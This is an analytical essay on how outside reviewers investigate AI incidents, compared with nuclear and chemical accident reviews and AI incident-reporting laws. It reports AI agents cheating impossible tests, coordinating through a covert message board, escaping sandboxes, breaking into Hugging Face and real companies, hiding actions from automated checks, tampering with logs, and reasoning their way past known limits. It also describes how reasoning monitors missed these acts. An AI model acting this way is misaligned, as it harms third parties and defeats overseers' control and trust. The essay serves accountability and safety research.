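The strongest case for secrecy comes from reviews that take place before an accident. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and gives the plant a confidential rating.

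INPO does not publish the results, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating can raise a company's insurance costs. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how pressure from other companies encouraged managers to improve. The companies had an interest in each other's safety because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Nuclear companies also compete less directly than most manufacturers, which makes it easier for them to open their plants to each other's engineers.

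American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have generated at full power, compared with about 90% since the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed, but so did tighter regulation, better equipment and years of experience. Every company that operated an American reactor joined INPO, so nobody can measure its share of the improvement by comparing members with similar American plants outside the system.

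The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania supports both sides of the argument. The NRC shut it down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years. Early in 1988 INPO sent the company a scathing assessment, and the two most senior executives soon left. Supporters of confidentiality can point out that INPO was blunter in private than most regulators are in public. But its private warnings had failed for years, and people living near the plant did not know about them.

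Critics have also tried to get INPO's reports through the courts. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for reports that INPO had shared with the agency. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. The ruling protected the NRC's access to such information but left outsiders unable to judge the quality of INPO's reviews.

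INPO's secrecy is easier to accept because its reviews supplement those of the NRC, which publishes its own inspection findings and can close a plant. Without the NRC, nobody outside the industry could tell whether a confidential rating reflected a safe plant or a lenient reviewer.

### Trade secrets and what a company can remove

Companies have legitimate secrets, and both American safety boards protect them without letting the company decide what the public may read.

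A company can ask the NTSB to withhold a trade secret. The agency may still share the information with Congress or other government departments, and it can publish the information if public health or safety requires it. Before publishing, the agency normally has to notify the company and consider its objections, but it can skip this step if the delay would be dangerous.

The CSB's rules treat its records as public by default. To keep information private, a company must convince the board that publication would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. It cannot use this argument to withhold data about the chemicals that escaped.

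In August 2008 an explosion at Bayer's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers. A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that had killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, stood less than 100 feet away. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board planned a public meeting, Bayer claimed that a port security law restricted what the board could discuss, because the plant had a dock on the river. The board postponed the meeting while it consulted the Coast Guard.

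In April 2009, William Buckner, the head of Bayer's American crop business, admitted to a House subcommittee that the company had also wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid pressure to reduce its stocks of the chemical. The CSB held its meeting two days later and published its full report in January 2011.

Investigators already had the evidence they needed to find out why the equipment had exploded, so Bayer's claim did not stop them. But if the claim had succeeded, residents would have known much less about the tank, and outside engineers could not have questioned whether the plant needed to store the chemical. A right to redact would have let Bayer withhold this information without making a legal argument or explaining itself to Congress. In 2011, under pressure from residents and a lawsuit, the company gave up making methyl isocyanate at the plant.

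## The six-day outside review of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The terms of the outside review of OpenAI's July 2026 incident gave the company a right to redact, which Bayer did not have. OpenAI also set the dates the team could examine and decided which evidence to share. METR described these terms in detail and published a timeline of the team's three visits, so readers can see how the findings changed as OpenAI shared more evidence.

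### The incident

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can break into software by using a specified flaw. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. But some tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages on a shared service for downloading software, and exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. METR counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, of which about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July.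 OpenAI started investigating on 19 July, when agents took control of part of its research systems and set off an alert, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were involved in the break-in.

### What the team could examine

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the shared service that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day.

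In practice the team studied about one week. OpenAI had replaced the shared service on 6 July, after heavy use by agents made it crash, and this erased the earlier messages. The team saw only one transcript from before then. (A transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its actions and often its written reasoning.)

Within those dates, the team could answer seven questions:

| Question | The team's answer |
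|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI mean to release them? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model not meant for release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To use only the specified flaw; those on the message board also received requests from other agents |
| What were the main steps? | Message board on 8 July, stolen passwords on 10 July, break-in on 11 July; Hugging Face shut out the last agents on 13 July |
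| What was the agents' reasoning? | Most wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked; many noted that the attack was out of bounds but continued |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from automatic checks, rarely from people |
| Did they work together? | Extensively; some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes; impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and large budgets gave some of them days to try |

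OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The other six resembled questions METR had proposed in a 28 July post on how to investigate such incidents. But METR had wanted much more, calling for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The review's terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The team also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies, or the later compromise of its systems. A root cause could easily lie in any of these areas.

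Other cases gave good reason to ask about a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had already collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

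All seven questions were about the agents or the test, not the decisions of the people in charge. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI disclosed this in its own report. Although 27 June fell within the review's dates, METR's team had no mandate to ask why the on-call team had given that advice, and a longer period would not have changed this.

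### The first visit, 29 to 31 July

OpenAI originally invited the team for two days. The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 more selected transcripts. Late on the last day, they received a full copy of the board, which had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

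The team spoke to about eight OpenAI researchers and submitted a draft on 1 August. They wrote in the draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was and had very little time with the larger datasets.

In scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, the reviewers found agents writing that an attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and then taking part anyway. A few transcripts are enough to prove that something happened, but not to show how common it was, who organised it, or that something else never happened.

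On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. To save time, they offered to go ahead without it if they could say in their report what data was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything, and invited them back to work on the data they had.

### The second visit, 5 and 6 August

The team now had about 285 transcripts and time to search all of them. They decoded many of the files on the message board, sorted the messages into basic types and better understood how agents reasoned about ethical limits. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

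The reviewers' most important finding was that their transcripts appeared to be missing most of the activity related to the Hugging Face attack. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages related to the attack, and the reviewers could find the writers of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. With a sample of 15, either figure could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, so OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack. It traced 25% of them and, allowing for some it had missed, estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

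The team therefore had not seen about 70 to 75% of what the agents had done. OpenAI had found the transcripts the team did have by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address, so they were not a random sample. Such a search is more likely to find agents that carried out the attack than agents that organised other work, and before 11 July most of the activity on the board concerned other ways of fooling the scorer.

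The team could measure this gap only by comparing the 285 transcripts with a separate record of the same events, which the message board provided. The Baker Panel and INSAG had no comparable way to measure how much was missing from the material that BP and the Soviet delegation gave them.

### The third visit, 15 and 16 August

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected every ExploitGym run from the two models between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main message board.

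The team traced another 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, a likely author for six more, and neither for the last one. The agents in the new set had therefore written well over 95% of the messages. But many transcripts had small gaps, so the team estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

With nearly all the transcripts, the team could see who had written each message, who had read it and what they did next. This corrected a basic misunderstanding about the word PHASEONE, which appeared throughout the messages. The team had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it was the name of an agent, and usually referred to a successor that gave out hundreds of assignments. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said the team learned only on the last day about the complex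 way the agents had organised themselves.

More complete data also made negative findings possible. The team searched all 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person about the cheating or the attack. Between three and six agents briefly considered it, but the team found none that did. The same result from 285 transcripts would have been weak evidence, because an agent that warned someone could have been in the missing transcripts. The team also found that agents had tampered with some records of their own actions, so even a complete set of transcripts would not have been fully reliable.

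### Was it access or time?

The three visits allow a comparison within one investigation, because the incident, the investigators and the questions stayed the same while the evidence grew. This avoids a weakness of most paired investigations, in which a new team brings different skills and interests.

The team's time on the premises also tripled, and they learned to read the agents' jargon. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process with AI from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute to 400 million. Some of the later findings probably resulted as much from the added time and computing power as from the new transcripts.

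Access is still the best explanation for the largest revisions. Even with another week, the team could not have worked out who was directing whom from transcripts that left out most of the agents. Extra transcripts would not have helped much without extra days, either. On the first visit, for example, the team received the full copy of the message board just before it had to leave.

If the review had ended on 31 July as planned, the public would have received a report without confident conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for repeating the test that exposed the gap and then filling most of it. But it had no obligation to do either, and the review team could not have required it to.

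### What the team could not test

The team never ran the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI (2026) had announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and restricted it from research access. OpenAI told the team that its own researchers could not use the model either.

Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct test of the cause. In a secure setting, investigators could have given the model the same tasks with one condition changed, such as by removing the impossible ones or explaining exactly how the scoring worked, and measured how often it still tried to break out. The NTSB could pump hot fluid through the valve from flight 427, but METR's team could only read what the agents had left behind, so their answer about the test's contribution is a plausible reconstruction rather than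 an experimental result.

The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems for data themselves, and could study the transcripts only in its offices. When they were writing elsewhere, they sometimes could not check a detail. In one case, they described an agent that had agreed to sacrifice its own task for the others, but could not confirm that it did so.

### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, more than three people could read in six days. The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

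These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team sometimes took a while to notice mistakes in it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of those they were analysing. For example, when an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Greenblatt joked that the whole effort was a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous".

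METR warned that its examples might be biased toward making the agents look better intentioned, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol might also have misled the team deliberately, since other copies of it had just cooperated in an attack they had recognised as out of bounds. METR found no specific case of lying but was not confident it would have noticed one. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the researchers did not think the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. They could have reduced the risk of deception by repeating some of the analysis with another developer's model. Running an openly available model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided sending the transcripts to a competitor.

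Some of the review's findings are better supported than others. The team estimated how complete the transcripts were using a method that OpenAI had repeated with a larger sample. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The analysis of why agents joined the attack is weaker because an AI sorted 100 agents by motive and the team had no time to inspect the results in detail.

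### What OpenAI could remove or influence

The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the team paraphrased others and labeled them as such. The limit mainly affected readers, since the investigators had already seen the originals. Outsiders cannot easily check a paraphrase, especially when the team was unsure what an agent had meant.

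OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model, which bears directly on the cause. METR stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers learn of significant gaps, although they have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

OpenAI's comments went beyond confidential details, and METR's team changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The team could not refuse a redaction, whereas Guidant's panel had been free to reject that company's suggestions.

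The team took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their main conclusions.

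METR was unusually candid in admitting that it had to consider whether OpenAI would ever give it access again. Good intentions cannot solve this problem. The NTSB can criticise Boeing more freely because it does not need Boeing's permission to investigate the next crash. Readers cannot tell which sentences METR would have written differently without this concern, so they should probably treat the report's factual findings as more reliable than its praise for OpenAI.

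METR nevertheless called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made staff available during a busy period and provided more data when the team asked. This is good reason to welcome the review as a first attempt, but it is a weaker argument for copying the review's terms, since much of the benefit came from OpenAI's willingness to do more than they required.

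### The critics and OpenAI's explanations

One of the strongest criticisms came from Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research. He told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the review covered only a small part of what had happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the later attack on OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

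OpenAI's explanation for the dates makes sense if the subject is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) had announced the review as an assessment of "model behavior", not of its security, and according to its technical report, the activity against its own systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. But the report shows a connection in the other direction. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator who had to stop at 13 July could not follow the consequences of the events under review.

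Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, objected to the limits on access. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also protect their intellectual property. The earlier cases support her, since the NTSB and the CSB both see trade secrets and then decide, under published rules, what to withhold. OpenAI's concern about secrets can justify keeping some details from the public, but it does not explain why investigators could not look into training.

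OpenAI's practical explanations are more convincing. Collecting records of this size takes time, and its staff were still trying to understand the incident themselves. OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings, though CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, not conducting a public inquiry. OpenAI told the New York Times that it would use what it had learned to better support future independent investigations.

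### What OpenAI said about the causes

OpenAI's own report covered the questions that METR's report could not. It attributed the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals.

Of the 898 tasks OpenAI used, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. The impossibility of these tasks may not be the only cause. An agent that fails to solve its task has longer to find the board than one that succeeds and can stop, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

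OpenAI's report described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR's concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had discovered how to generate the answer to any task, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

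METR's explanation fits the order of events better, because agents that already had the answers had less reason to steal them. The two motives overlapped, however. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions more securely would not have stopped agents that were looking for the scorer. METR and Redwood also stressed this point in a statement to Forlini, reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It is probably the clearest example of what the outside review added to the company's account.

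OpenAI looked further back than METR, at how the main model had behaved in training. It found that cheating and attempts to get into surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. In one exercise, an agent had to give a post on a mock social media site a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Agents had also learned to leave each other messages without permission. OpenAI thought this habit probably came from exercises in which they were supposed to collaborate.

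These findings come closest to a root cause, because better training could prevent many incidents besides this one. They are also why "rare and unexpected" sounds too reassuring. The particular combination may have been unusual, but by OpenAI's account the behaviour had been growing for some time, and agents had been using message boards since May. METR's terms excluded the training analysis, and nobody else outside OpenAI has published a check of it.

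OpenAI made a similar claim about its safeguards. In a new test, it found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. METR thought one of the missing safeguards, a filter for dangerous hacking requests, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it could not investigate this.

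The report was least informative about decisions inside the company. OpenAI disclosed that around 26 May one of its teams had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. A month later the on-call staff let the run continue. After the crash in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand the significance of the message board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It did not explain why the warnings did not reach the people who could act on them. The Kemeny Commission used company files and sworn testimony to trace a similar lost warning, but METR's team had neither the power nor the mandate to do so.

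## What AI companies and laws now offer outside investigators

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records for similar cases. On 23 July 2026 it began reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It published an explanation on 30 July and revised it substantially within six weeks.

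### Three break-ins during security tests

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a computer and retrieve a piece of secret information. Claude's instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the secret.

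Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what each model did. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It stole credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs of the exercise, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on.

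Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it first tried to find money for a phone number so that it could get one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it gave the year as 2026.

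The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure occurs when the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. But Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

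The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. Without the review, they might never have found out.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational failure. The first was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the models knew they were on the real internet.

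Anthropic published a fuller assessment on 9 September. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, because it had based them on Claude's own account of its beliefs, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The new evidence came mostly from resampling. Researchers returned to a point in a transcript, edited the evidence shown to the model and ran it again to see whether it acted differently. Stronger signs that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that it did not attack only because it thought nothing was real.

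In another test, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough and the original had interpreted it in a biased way. Attempts to examine the model's internal activity gave weak support for this explanation.

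Resampling also changed the findings about the other two models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its main fault was failing to check for authorisation. The research model's decision to stop, the most encouraging detail in the July report, may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Investigators could not have learned this from the original transcript alone.

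Such experiments, which METR's team could not run at OpenAI, are better evidence of cause than reading transcripts, but they have limits. Anthropic also built a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise and found that the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models always stated first that they were in a simulation. They were right, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside one.

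Anthropic then searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behaviour did not become more common during the training runs it examined, which suggests that the training exercises were not directly rewarding it. Adding exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced the behaviour.

The August post proposed, as a partial explanation, that some training exercises reward cheating. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in the July cases.

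Anthropic's account of how the flawed exercises got into training comes closer to an organisational cause. By spring 2026 the company was producing exercises faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the exercises in use, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In testing, it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

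The July and September reports cover the same company and the same incidents. The first appeared a week after the review began and the second after nearly seven weeks, so time and a better method probably account for most of the difference between them. Anthropic was right to disclose early, since the victims needed to know, but wrong to offer a diagnosis at the same time. An aviation investigator's preliminary report would have given the facts and left the cause open.

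### The fourth incident and the agreement with METR

While assembling transcripts for outside investigators at METR in August, Anthropic's staff found a set of tests with internet access that the July search had overlooked. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan picked out and found no further incidents as serious.

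That result is reassuring, but it depends on the reviewer. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring tools, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. METR had a similar problem with its AI analysts at OpenAI.

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can continue if both sides agree. METR may study transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. In July, Anthropic had described plans to let METR run the models involved, which would allow METR to repeat the resampling experiments.

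These terms improve on those of the OpenAI review in two ways. METR can look beyond the dates of the incidents for a wider pattern. It can also ask staff about decisions, such as why neither company checked the internet connection before the tests. The July report attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular but did not explain how it arose. However, employees still work for the company under investigation, and permission to speak does not protect them from the consequences.

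METR has not yet published any findings, so the revised explanation still comes only from Anthropic. METR's *Updates* page listed no report on these incidents on 23 November, and its home page listed none on 5 December. If work began when Anthropic announced the agreement, the first eight weeks ended by early November. METR may have asked for more time or may be negotiating redactions, so the delay is not necessarily a bad sign.

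### Eleven weeks of access and a heavily redacted report

In November, METR published a separate study of how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the company's research. It was not an incident investigation, but it is the best available example of what happens to the findings when outsiders get deep access.

METR's work lasted about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training and computing power and results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

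Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is why other experts would want to see it.

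Readers can judge METR's reasoning for themselves only where the evidence stayed in the report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes one such case, in which staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally faster.

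Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

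The safety argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also benefits from keeping the same details secret, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular deletion. Unlike in an NTSB investigation, the company that benefited from secrecy decided what to withhold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same right to redact, partly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

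A smaller review in October had much weaker formal terms. Anthropic could veto publication altogether, but it made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had seen only an internal version of one company report, so they probably had few secrets to publish. A company may readily allow publication when it has granted little access, so the terms are better tested when outsiders have seen something valuable.

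### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over publication

In September Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The main result so far is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's.

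Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started working this way. The team has six people, according to a Reuters report that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

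Anthropic cannot veto what the team concludes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. This gives METR some leverage, since a company may hesitate to delete a passage if the evaluator can publicly call the deletion unjustified, but the company still makes the final decision.

METR got these terms after a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. Another said the problem is hard to resolve through negotiation because the information a company considers most valuable may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. The day before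 Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Only METR has the third tier, which has the strongest terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

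OpenAI has let outsiders into its systems for work beyond the July incident. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Such tests can find a weak safeguard before anyone gets hurt, but like the inspection of the Longview tank, they are not designed to explain why managers left it weak.

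The terms of METR's recent work vary more than the common description "independent" suggests:

| Work by METR | Time | Evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the OpenAI incident, with Redwood Research | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and interviews with staff | OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's chapter on misalignment | A short review | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact; it removed nothing |
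| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic | About 11 weeks | Internal data, unreleased results and interviews | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |
| Investigation of the four Anthropic incidents | Eight weeks, extendable | Transcripts beyond the incident dates, and staff | No report by 5 December |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | Began by mid-October | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Narrow redactions that METR can contest; no veto on findings |

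An embedded team could make a later incident investigation much faster because it would already know the systems and the people, and could ask staff to preserve records on the first day. METR's team at OpenAI spent much of its six days learning what data existed. But an evaluator who has worked beside a safety team for months may later have to criticise that team, or explain why the evaluators themselves missed the warning signs.

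Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should make it less dependent on any one developer's goodwill. But it still relies on developers for invitations and free access to their models.

### What the law requires after an incident

All of these arrangements depend on agreements that a company could decline to renew. Current laws on advanced AI give governments some information about incidents but mostly leave it to the developer to explain them.

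California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it does not have to include a cause.

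The definition is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from tampering with a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under this definition, Anthropic probably did not have to report its four incidents, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the company found no sign that Claude had tried to hide its actions. OpenAI's case is less clear because its agents evaded automatic checks and altered records.

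The California act does not require an outside audit or investigation, and it gives the emergency office no special power to demand transcripts or question staff. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who speaks to one depends mainly on the company's permission.

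New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreed start date of 1 January 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline will help officials respond to an emergency, but Anthropic's first week of analysis suggests that it will do little to explain one.

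The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, fills in the details:

| Rule | First report | Does it require an explanation of the cause? | Power to demand evidence |
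|---|---|---|---|
| California's act | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No | None specific to incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | It requires a report, not an outside investigation | A state office oversees developers |
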